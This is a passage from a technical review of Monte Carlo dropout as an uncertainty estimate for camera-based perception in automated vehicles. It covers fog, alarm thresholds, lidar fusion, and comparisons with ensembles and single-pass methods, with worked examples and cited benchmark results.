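The dropout rate can instead be learned from the data, as in Concrete Dropout. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis (2016), proves for linear regression that the best dropout rate goes to zero as the data grow without limit, so the distribution over weights collapses to a single point. In its test on artificial data, adding examples lowered the learned rates, much as in the Concrete Dropout paper, and also lowered the epistemic standard deviation.

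Learning the rate can go wrong. The same chapter compares the evidence lower bound (ELBO) with test log-likelihood at three assumed noise levels. They agreed well at two levels, but at the third, a rate of 0.5 gave a better ELBO than no dropout and a worse test log-likelihood. Choosing the rate by hand is also unreliable, because a rate that suits one network and dataset may not suit another. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that 0.1 worked best for its networks on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 but did badly for a ResNet-18 classifier on the much larger ImageNet collection, so it used 0.05 there.

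Ordinary dropout can also behave better than the formula suggests. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) trained networks on between 1 and 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 and ran 50 dropout passes. Mutual information fell as the training set grew, but an epistemic estimate based on the variance of the raw scores did not fall consistently. Softmax may explain the difference, because more training tends to push the raw scores of the classes further apart. Once one class is far ahead, the passes give it nearly the same probability even if their raw scores vary as much as before. Osband's objection is therefore more serious for distances and box coordinates than for class probabilities.

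### What the formula predicts in fog

Suppose four units feed an output, each with a weight of 1 and an activation of 1, with no bias and a drop rate of 0.2. The output's mean is 4 and its variance is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. If fog halves every activation, the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation to 0.5.

If the output is a distance or a box coordinate, weaker evidence halves the estimated uncertainty. A class score behaves differently because a sigmoid turns the raw output into a probability. Raw outputs of 4 and 2 become probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.88. Four units have only 16 possible dropout masks, so the scores are easy to compute exactly.

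| | Clear air | Activations halved |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw output | 4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of raw output | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean probability over all masks | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Standard deviation of probability | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.027 | 0.023 |

Predictive entropy nearly triples, the spread of the probabilities rises by about half, and mutual information falls slightly. So for the same network and object, measured uncertainty in fog rises or falls depending on the score. An engineer who chose mutual information because it is supposed to detect unfamiliar images would get no warning.

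Raising the drop rate doesn't correct this. With the same weights, a rate of 0.5 doubles the standard deviation of the raw output to 2 in clear air and 1 in fog, so the foggy value is still half the clear one. A new rate changes the scale of the spread, and therefore the alarm threshold, but images ranked by spread stay in the same order.

Biases and normalisation layers can change these results. A bias of −2 would shift the raw outputs to 2 and 0, giving the foggy object a probability of 0.5 at its mean output without altering the spread. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, divides each image's features by their own standard deviation. If fog halved all the features, this would bring the spread back to 1. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode uses stored statistics, so the features can stay weakened. Real fog also affects distant objects more than near ones, and raindrops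 or sensor noise can make some units respond more strongly. The four-unit example shows how the spread can fall, but measurements are needed to find out how often this happens in a real detector.

### All passes draw on the same features

A unit with an activation of zero adds nothing to the sum in the variance formula. Suppose four units respond to pedestrians, and a person in a dark coat at night activates none of them. If the output has a bias of −4, every pass gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.018, the same as for an empty road. Dropout switches units off, so it has no effect on units that are already at zero, and the passes would agree at any drop rate.

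A network can also turn very different images into nearly identical features, a problem called feature collapse. If early layers give a black sky nearly the same features as a building wall, later layers cannot tell the two apart, and dropout in those layers gives the sky the same low spread as a real building. Dropout before the collapse could vary the features, but early dropout also hurt some detectors the most.

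DDU, one of the single-pass methods in the CARLA tests, limits how much each layer can squeeze or stretch the distances between images. This is meant to prevent feature collapse, but it is unreliable. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet using a ResNet-50 classifier, and DDU was the worst at separating damaged images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.675.

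Dropout's passes all start from one set of trained weights, so they are variations on a single solution. In *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019), Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled around one trained solution, including by dropout, made similar predictions. Networks trained separately from different random starts, which can learn different features, disagreed more at comparable accuracy.

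*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) interprets dropout more favourably, as an implicit form of the bootstrap, a statistical method that refits a model to many resampled versions of its data. Each mask removes some of what the network learned, so predictions should vary between passes roughly as they would between networks trained on different samples. But the paper also acknowledges that dropping units at test time doesn't properly reproduce training on different subsets. A network that was never trained on night images has a more basic problem, because masks can only remove what it learned from other images.

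Ensembles can still have that problem. When Postels and colleagues lowered the simulated sun below the horizon, all their networks labelled most of the sky as building. Osband and colleagues propose adding a different fixed, random network to each member of an ensemble. Training then makes the members' outputs similar on the training data but allows them to differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this reproduces exact Bayesian inference. They tested the method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, so its benefit for cameras in fog is unproven.

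Unlike tuning the drop rate, adding training images from the missing conditions can correct errors that every dropout sample shares. The network can use those images to learn features that still work there.

### What a dropout distribution cannot represent

Imagine a network trained on bright images and very dark ones, with nothing from dusk. Its uncertainty should be higher at dusk than at either end. A network with one hidden layer of ordinary rectified units cannot manage this if dropout acts on that layer. To keep the algebra simple, let one number x stand for brightness. Each unit then has the activation

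a_i = max(0, u_i × x + c_i)

where u_i and c_i are learned constants. Its square is zero up to some point and then curves upwards, or the mirror image of that. The variance is a sum of such curves with positive multipliers, so it can never bulge upwards between two points. If the variance of a distance estimate is 4 m² at both the bright and the dark end, it is at most 4 m² at dusk. Changing the drop rate stretches the curve without giving it a bulge.

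Foong and colleagues study this limitation for dropout and other approximations in *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks can represent high uncertainty in the gap, but they found that training often failed to produce it. They used small, low-dimensional datasets for which they could compute good reference answers. Testing is still needed to find out whether a detector trained on noon and midnight is too certain at dusk.

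Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) criticize the method more broadly in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, with its popularity in medical imaging as their target. They fitted a curve with 10 weights to noisy data from a known function. Ten weights allow 1,024 dropout masks, and none of the resulting curves matched the true function, so dropout assigned that function zero probability.

Even if dropout gives the true weights a probability of zero, a thousand curves could still include some close to the truth. A Gaussian distribution also gives any exact set of weights a probability of zero, although its density there is positive. The stronger criticism concerns where the curves lie. Each mask zeroes some entries of one trained weight vector, so the distribution has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one. If the data support two very different solutions, a single weight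 vector cannot place peaks at both. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the peaks reflect the design of dropout rather than the data.

The critics also suggest another interpretation, in which dropout doesn't approximate the original model but changes it by adding a prior that switches weights off at random. The method draws its masks from that prior without fitting them to the data. Gal reaches a similar view in a thesis chapter that starts from a "spike and slab" prior, which allows each row of weights to be exactly zero or to come from a wide Gaussian. The best approximation then looks much like dropout, except that each row's dropout rate is learned from the data. Both the critics and the method's main proponent therefore identify the fixed rate as a departure from Bayesian inference. Learning the rate reduces that departure but doesn't remove the artificial peaks.

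How much this matters depends on how the theory is used. Hron (2018) distinguishes using a Bayesian reading to explain how dropout behaves from using it to suggest better versions of dropout. The reading has arguably succeeded at suggesting better versions, such as those with learned drop rates. Because it is weaker at explaining dropout's behavior, a dropout score deserves no special trust for being "Bayesian", and its reliability has to be shown in tests, like that of an ordinary network's confidence.

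### Mutual information does not isolate missing knowledge

Mutual information is meant to rise when the network lacks training and to stay level when the image lacks detail. It is calculated as predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single passes. With two classes, predictive entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the single passes have an average entropy of 0.8 bits, mutual information cannot exceed 0.2 bits, however unfamiliar the image is. Fog flattens the probabilities on each pass, which lowers the maximum value of the score that is supposed to detect fog as unfamiliar.

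De Jong and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences with two photographs. One shows an unfamiliar object in plain view, which should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and a person could help by naming it. In the other, the object is hidden, which should raise only aleatoric uncertainty, and the remedy is a new picture. However, they report that the unfamiliar object lowers the aleatoric estimate and the hidden one raises both estimates. A car that used these estimates to decide whether to ask for help or wait for a clearer view could choose wrongly.

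Mucsányi and colleagues split predictive entropy into two estimates, expected entropy and mutual information, and measured the rank correlation between them for 12 methods, including dropout and deep ensembles. The correlation was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-10. An image with a high value on one estimate usually had a high value on the other, so knowing both added little to knowing one.

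De Jong and colleagues dispute this test because hard images may be both noisy and rare in the training set, in which case good estimates should correlate. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and put the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45, but they based that figure partly on the epistemic estimates of the networks under test. Their better evidence is that two separate methods can have a much lower correlation. Ordinary softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, had a correlation of only 0.15.

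De Jong and colleagues avoided the dispute by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Adding training images should lower epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, but the aleatoric estimate rose with the size of the training set for all the methods they tried on CIFAR-10. In a second experiment, they gave random labels to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images, which adds noise without altering the images themselves. Mutual information stayed fairly steady until all the labels were random, when it fell. The alternative based on raw scores did worse, and its epistemic estimate rose with the noise.

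The two groups disagree about correlation but agree that the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fails, at least on the aleatoric side. Neither group separated weather from other image damage. Fog changes the image itself and can raise both kinds of uncertainty at once, so its effects are harder to separate than those of random labels. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had already found aleatoric estimates unreliable on images unlike the training data. Ensembles separated the two kinds best among the methods they compared.

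Replacing mutual information with variance is unlikely to help much. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains that the leading term of a series expansion for mutual information is proportional to the variance of the class probabilities, averaged over the classes. The two scores therefore tend to move together, though the four-unit example is an exception. Tuning the drop rate can help a little more. De Jong and colleagues combined their two experiments into a single error score, and choosing the drop rate that minimised it improved the separation. Tuning does not remove the ceiling on mutual information, however, because the ceiling follows from the definition.

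### Calibration on damaged images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the best-known large test of uncertainty under distribution shift, compared dropout, deep ensembles and other methods on images with increasing levels of artificial damage. Calibration got worse for every method as the damage increased, though ensembles generally performed best. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked well on clean images but much less well on damaged ones. A correction fitted in clear weather can therefore leave the uncertainty estimate too low in fog.

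Later results support the first finding more firmly than the second. Calibration also worsened sharply in MUAD's severe weather, but dropout did better there than the ensemble.

The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues qualifies both findings. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the networks became worse at ranking their own mistakes as their accuracy fell. On damaged ImageNet images, the AUROC for detecting mistakes stayed almost constant while accuracy dropped from 78.5 to less than 25 per cent. They present dropout's results as typical of nearly all the methods. ECE also held up better on ImageNet, but they report it only for the mildest level of damage, so it does not refute the findings of Ovadia and colleagues on severe damage.

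Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied training pictures may explain the difference. If so, more varied training data could make uncertainty estimates more robust without changing dropout. On undamaged ImageNet pictures, most methods came within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC for spotting mistakes, which leaves little for repeated passes to add. The rankings of methods also differed substantially between the two datasets for 9 of 13 tasks, so results from either dataset may not carry over to driving scenes.

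Safety can fall seriously even when AUROC stays constant. Suppose an alarm flags 80 per cent of wrong predictions and 25 per cent of right ones in any weather. When 78.5 per cent of all predictions are right, about 93 per cent of the unflagged ones are right. When only 25 per cent are right, that share falls to 56 per cent, although the alarm distinguishes wrong predictions from right ones as well as before. A stricter threshold would remove more mistakes but also reject more correct predictions. Setting it properly requires labelled images from the same bad conditions, so it can't be calibrated for conditions that nobody has photographed.

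## Using the estimate in a vehicle, and the methods that compete with it

An uncertainty score improves safety only if the vehicle responds to it. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog, airborne dust and similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian. Any vehicle that relies on cameras needs this ability, whichever method it uses to estimate uncertainty.

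### Choosing a threshold

Developers first have to define the failure that the alarm should catch, for example a frame in which the detector misses a road user closer than the car's stopping distance. They can then set the threshold in five steps:

1. Collect labelled drives in clear weather, fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness, and keep them out of training.
2. Run the network with the same dropout settings and number of passes as in the car.
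3. Mark each frame as dangerous or safe and record its uncertainty score.
4. For each candidate threshold, measure the catch rate (the share of dangerous frames above it) and the false-alarm rate (the share of safe frames above it).
5. Choose a threshold on some of the drives and check both rates on the others.

The data split has to keep all frames from the same drive together, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. For the same reason, the number of separate dangerous scenes matters more than the number of frames. If an alarm catches all of 100 independent dangerous scenes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

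The best threshold depends on the response. If p is the probability that the danger is real, responding is worthwhile when

p > cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + cost of an ignored danger)

If ignoring a danger is 100 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down whenever p is above about 1 per cent. An emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash, so it needs a higher threshold. If a needless stop is a quarter as bad as an ignored danger, the car should stop only when p exceeds 20 per cent. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) accordingly proposes several thresholds, which would trigger a notification, a reduction in speed and finally a transition to a safe state.

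### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of frames are dangerous, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of them but also fires on 5 per cent of safe frames. In 10,000 frames, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and fires on 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. It therefore fires on about one frame in 17, or almost twice a second at 30 frames per second, and 15 per cent of the alarms are real. With the costs above, a 15 per cent chance of danger justifies slowing down but not an emergency stop.

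Raising the catch rate to 100 per cent would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, because the false alarms come from the much larger number of safe frames. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.9 per cent, with the same catch rate, would make half the alarms real.

The share of alarms that are real also changes with the weather. If 10 per cent of frames in fog are dangerous and the alarm's two rates stay the same, 67 per cent of the alarms are real. The car should therefore respond more strongly to the same score in fog than on a clear day, provided it can detect the fog some other way.

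A car can also ignore isolated alarms by responding only when at least three of the last five frames exceed the threshold. If the errors in different frames were independent, this would raise the catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent and lower the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.12 per cent. About 90 per cent of alarms would then be real.

Actual gains will be smaller because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. A shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next four, and smoothing can't remove an error that lasts as long as the window. Smoothing also adds delay. At 30 frames per second, the third alarm comes at least 67 ms after the first, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled 1.9 m.

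The car also needs a rule for ending its response. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues simulated a car approaching a partly hidden stop sign on a rainy night. The detectors' mean confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m from the sign, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and reached the required 0.75 only at about 12.5 m. The researchers warn that such a drop could make a car release its brakes too early. An uncertainty alarm can fluctuate in the same way, so it should switch on at one level of uncertainty and switch off at a lower one.

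### Slowing down or handing over

To choose a safe speed, the car has to know how far away it can still recognise objects. Vassilev and colleagues use a simple formula for the stopping distance in metres:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction)

Suppose tests show that, above a certain uncertainty score, the detector recognises pedestrians reliably only within 20 m. To stop within that distance with a reaction time of one second, the car can drive at no more than about 40 km/h on dry asphalt (friction 0.75) or 28 km/h on a wet road (friction 0.25). The dropout score doesn't give a distance, so developers have to use labelled images to measure how detection range varies with the score.

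Handing control to a person takes longer, and that person has to see through the same fog as the car's sensors. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of up to 8 seconds when an automated system disengages. A car at 100 km/h covers 222 m in 8 seconds, so it should start slowing down before the driver takes over.

### A monitor for unfamiliar conditions

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. Vogt and colleagues at the car-parts supplier ZF built a dropout monitor to detect when a vehicle leaves this domain. They trained the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on street images from BDD10K, which has 9,000 images with pixel labels. Once the network was trained, they added a dropout layer after every convolutional layer.

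Their score uses only the winning class of each pass. For every pixel,

uncertainty = 1 − exp(v_max / T) / Σ exp(v_c / T)

Here v_c is the number of passes that choose class c, v_max is the largest of these counts, and the sum covers only classes with at least one vote. The frame's score is the average over all its pixels.

With five passes, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.35 and a 3–2 split scores 0.45. The researchers wanted the score to smooth over small disagreements and amplify large ones, but this formula does the opposite, since the first dissenting vote raises the score the most. Disagreement about a small pedestrian also barely changes the result, because the score is averaged over the frame.

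They tested the monitor with five passes and a drop rate of 0.2, and measured Spearman's rank correlation between the images' uncertainty and their actual error. For networks trained only on daytime images, the correlation was 0.68 by day, 0.68 at dawn and 0.77 at night. For networks trained only on clear weather, it was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. Images with higher uncertainty tended to have more errors, and the relationship was about as strong in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones.

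These results on real photographs are encouraging, but Vogt and colleagues report no catch rate or false-alarm rate for any threshold. They compare the monitor with ordinary confidence only on rotated handwritten digits, where the correlation with error was 0.93 for the monitor and 0.84 for ordinary confidence. So the street tests do not show that the repeated passes were necessary.

A rank correlation measures order and not size, so the monitor's correlations below 1 do not support Vogt and colleagues' further inference that it underestimates errors. For the same reason, the correlations do not support their claim that the method "guarantees expected model performance".

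To save time, the researchers also tried running one pass per video frame and comparing the results over several frames. Nine passes on a single frame gave a mean uncertainty of 0.035, while one pass on each of nine frames gave 0.065 at 30 frames per second and 0.118 at the lowest frame rate they tested. Movement between frames raises the multi-frame score, so on a motorway it could constantly exceed a threshold set in slow traffic.

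### Weighting the camera against lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it does not depend on daylight. A car with both sensors can rely more on lidar when the camera is uncertain, but comparing their uncertainty scores directly would be a mistake. In *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Lou, Song and colleagues found that dense fog greatly increased the camera's uncertainty about the position of false boxes, while lidar's fell slightly. Fog can also make lidar detections worse.

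The UMoE system learns how to interpret each sensor's score. Each detector makes ten dropout passes through its output head. UMoE measures how much a box's class uncertainty differs from that of correct detections on validation images. It also divides the spread of the box's coordinates by the box's diagonal, so that near objects don't seem uncertain just because their boxes are large. A small network for each sensor processes these values, and another network gives every box a new confidence score. An existing fusion method then combines the two sets of boxes.

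The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, without and with UMoE, for two pairs of lidar and camera detectors.

| Test | Scenes | SECOND and RetinaNet | PointPillars and RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1,536 | 47.97 → 48.41 | 43.73 → 45.46 |
| Dense fog | 88 | 31.92 → 35.48 | 27.80 → 37.18 |
| Snow | 1,161 | 41.14 → 44.25 | 40.16 → 40.28 |
| Artificial bright spot on the camera image | 1,885 | 78.28 → 81.80 | 78.28 → 80.31 |

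The first three rows come from one dataset and the last from another, KITTI. UMoE improved both pairs in fog but only one noticeably in snow. Its largest gain was 10.67 points, for easy cars in fog. Lou and colleagues repeated the test of the first pair ten times and found its gains in fog and snow statistically significant. But repeated runs can't show whether the result would hold beyond those 88 foggy scenes.

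It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from dropout. The researchers removed parts of UMoE one at a time, but every version kept some kind of uncertainty score. They did not test the same added networks with only the detectors' ordinary confidence scores, a setup that might have produced part of the improvement.

The Monte Carlo dropout passes slowed RetinaNet from 40 frames per second to 6, SECOND from 24 to 11 and PointPillars from 40 to 15. Accuracy improved little after five passes, so a working system could probably halve the number of passes. Lou and colleagues also acknowledge that UMoE can't compensate for losing both sensors at once.

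### Checking an estimate of scene difficulty

*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses dropout for a narrower purpose. Its system saves electricity by running a small perception model in easy scenes and a large one in difficult scenes. A classifier sorts camera images into four levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the car uses only cameras and skips five frames between runs, so at 20 frames per second it runs perception every 0.3 seconds. At the highest level, it processes every frame with its largest combined camera and lidar model.

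Mistaking a foggy road for an easy one would be dangerous, so the classifier's small output head makes ten dropout passes. If the variance of the most probable level's probability exceeds 0.02, the system switches to the highest level. The large image encoder runs only once, so the extra passes add little computation.

Among the flagged results, the classifier had underestimated the difficulty in 52.1 per cent of cases, overestimated it in 35.6 per cent and been correct in 12.3 per cent. It was therefore wrong in almost 88 per cent of flagged cases, compared with about 5 per cent of all images. Xia and colleagues do not report how many images the check flagged, so the share of errors it caught is unknown.

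A false alarm here only wastes some electricity, so this is a much easier use of dropout than triggering an emergency stop. The fallback has limits, though, because even the largest model scored only 0.72 on the most difficult scenes, below the system's target of 0.74. The driving tests took place in a simulator without pedestrians.

### How the alternatives work

The methods below can replace Monte Carlo dropout or work alongside it.

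| Method | What raises the uncertainty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement between masked versions of one network | T passes, or T partial passes if dropout comes late |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between separately trained networks | A training run, stored weights and a pass for each network |
| Feature distance or density | Internal features unlike those of the training images | One pass and a comparison with the training features |
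| Evidential learning | Little evidence for any class | One pass, after training with a special loss |
| Test-time augmentation | Disagreement between altered copies of the image | One pass per copy |
| Recalibration | A correction that lowers confidence | Almost nothing while driving, but needs labelled images |
| Weather or visibility classifier | Signs of fog, rain or darkness in the whole image | One pass of a small additional network |

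Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles for predicting how well a model will drive. An offline test compares a model's outputs with recorded expert driving, which is safer than letting the model drive but often misses failures that matter on the road. The researchers weighted each error by the model's uncertainty, so that mistakes in uncertain situations counted for more, and compared the result with the models' driving scores in the CARLA simulator. Those scores combine route completion with penalties for collisions and other violations.

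With dropout, the weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier offline measure. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation to 0.80. Based on the squared correlations, the weighted error accounts for 48 per cent of the variation in driving scores with dropout and 64 per cent with the ensemble.

This is a clear advantage for ensembles when choosing a model, rather than when warning a moving car. Aich and colleagues also did not separate bad weather from other conditions in this comparison. On longer outdoor routes with a small remote-controlled car, the ordinary average error matched the driving score better than the dropout-weighted error did.

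Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied fog and low light more directly. They combined two YOLO detectors with three transformer-based ones and measured the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence scores for a stop sign. In a standard deep ensemble, by contrast, all members share a design. All five detectors were trained on COCO, so gaps in that dataset may affect them all.

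The simulated car approached the sign at 30 miles per hour. To pass the test, the five detectors needed a mean confidence of at least 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of the sign, 25.55 m. Confidences below 0.20 counted as zero. At least four detectors had to detect the sign, because the mean could not exceed 0.60 if two missed it.

Fog density and the height of the sun had the greatest effect across 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction. The lowest setting for the sun was 10° below the horizon, so the result for sun height concerns darkness more than glare. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every test, but their own example gives a wet-road distance of 50.72 m, so the criterion was too lenient in heavy rain.

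One clear-weather test shows a danger of relying on disagreement alone. As the car approached an altered stop sign, the detectors' mean confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15. The standard deviation also fell, because all the detectors now gave the sign low confidence. An alarm based only on this spread would have become less likely to fire as detection got worse. The same can happen with dropout passes, but detectors with different designs are more likely to disagree because they can pick up different features.

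**Single-pass methods.** Feature-based methods measure how unusual an image looks inside the network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, store features from a quarter of the training images and calculate, for each location in a new image,

initial uncertainty = distance to the nearest stored feature at the same location

A large distance can mean that fog has degraded the image or that the car has reached an unfamiliar but clearly visible place. CRUISE therefore refines the map with a vision-language model, which relates images to text, and then gives uncertain areas less weight when it combines the sensor data. Simpler density methods have a mixed record, and DDU was no better than guessing at identifying pixels the model got wrong in CARLA.

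Evidential networks replace class probabilities with amounts of evidence. A common version computes

uncertainty = number of classes / (number of classes + total evidence)

With two classes, uncertainty is 0.1 when the network produces 18 units of evidence for "car" and 1 when it produces no evidence for either class. This works only if the network has learned to produce little evidence for unfamiliar images, and nothing guarantees that it will do so for fog that was not in its training data. PostNet addresses this by deriving the evidence from the density of training features near those of the new image.

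Wang and colleagues compared CRUISE with four other methods on artificially over-exposed and under-exposed images. The table gives average precision for detection and mIoU for segmentation after sensor fusion.

| Method | Detection, over-exposed | Detection, under-exposed | Segmentation, over-exposed | Segmentation, under-exposed | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.12 | 60.20 | 43.77 | 29.98 | Not given |
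| InfMCD | 64.47 | 63.25 | 44.53 | 30.14 | 0.58–0.60 |
| InfNoise | 64.94 | 63.18 | 44.66 | 31.73 | 0.53–0.62 |
| LDU | 65.07 | 62.87 | 45.00 | 30.38 | 0.47–0.55 |
| CRUISE | 65.58 | 66.01 | 46.68 | 33.97 | 0.64–0.70 |

Judging by its name, InfMCD is presumably Monte Carlo dropout applied only at inference. If so, its results may understate how well a network trained with dropout would perform. InfMCD was competitive with the other baselines in detection but close to the bottom in segmentation. LDU, which needs only one pass, did slightly better than InfMCD in three of the four tests and ran faster.

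CRUISE was the most accurate method in all four tests, with its largest leads on dark images, but also the slowest. On over-exposed detection images it led by only half a point, and under a second way of calculating average precision LDU scored higher, 64.85 to 64.29. Wang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the vision-language model on unusual training images, including night and snow, which could explain some of CRUISE's success in the dark. The scores measure the accuracy of the combined perception system, not how well each method identified its own mistakes.

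CRUISE takes 0.7 seconds to process a frame, and a car at 100 km/h travels 19 m in that time. The InfMCD version is only slightly faster, so neither could serve as a real-time alarm at that speed without much faster hardware or software.

Test-time augmentation runs the network on altered copies of the same image, for example flipped, cropped or brightened. It requires no change to the network, so it suits networks without dropout layers. The result depends heavily on the choice of alterations. Mirroring a foggy image leaves the fog unchanged, so the network may make the same mistake on every copy. Changing the brightness is more relevant to poor light, but it can't restore details that the sensor never recorded. Wang and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

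**Recalibration.** Temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a yes-or-no score of 3 gives a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.95, whether the picture is clear or foggy. This makes confidence more realistic but doesn't help the car find the worst detections, because the order of the scores stays the same. A correction fitted in clear weather can fail in fog. Developers could fit separate corrections for different conditions, but the car would then have to recognise each condition reliably.

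A weather and visibility classifier can detect fog even when the main network is confidently wrong, and it can signal when more dangerous frames are likely. But it can't identify which bounding boxes are wrong, and weather is an imperfect guide to performance. Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost almost no accuracy in fog, so a car using them would often have slowed down unnecessarily if it slowed for every foggy image.

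Xia and colleagues avoid part of that problem by training their classifier on the detector's results instead of weather labels. They run a detector on labelled images, sort the images by its score and divide them into four equal groups. The classifier learns to predict the group from the image alone. It was 94.9 per cent accurate, compared with 86.7 per cent for a lighter network that used about a seventh of the energy. But the classifier learned which images are hard for one detector, so a different detector might need a new classifier.

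### When dropout is the reasonable choice

Dropout is most attractive when a team has one good network, can fine-tune it with dropout, and lacks the resources to train or store several copies. It also helps if the random layers can go near the output without weakening the score too much, because most of the network then runs only once. The best use in a moving car is to trigger a mild response, such as slowing slightly or switching to a more capable perception model.

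Processing speed matters much less away from the road. Engineers can run 50 passes overnight to find images worth labelling, or to compare several versions of a driving model before a road test. If they have the computing resources for an ensemble, Aich and colleagues' results favour it. Testing both methods is still worthwhile, because dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble on MUAD's severe-weather images.

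Before adopting Monte Carlo dropout, a team should test whether it catches more errors than single-pass entropy at the same false-alarm rate, using held-out images from the conditions the car will face. Even if it does, the car needs a separate check on visibility or distance, because every pass can produce the same wrong label, such as empty road where a pedestrian is hidden.
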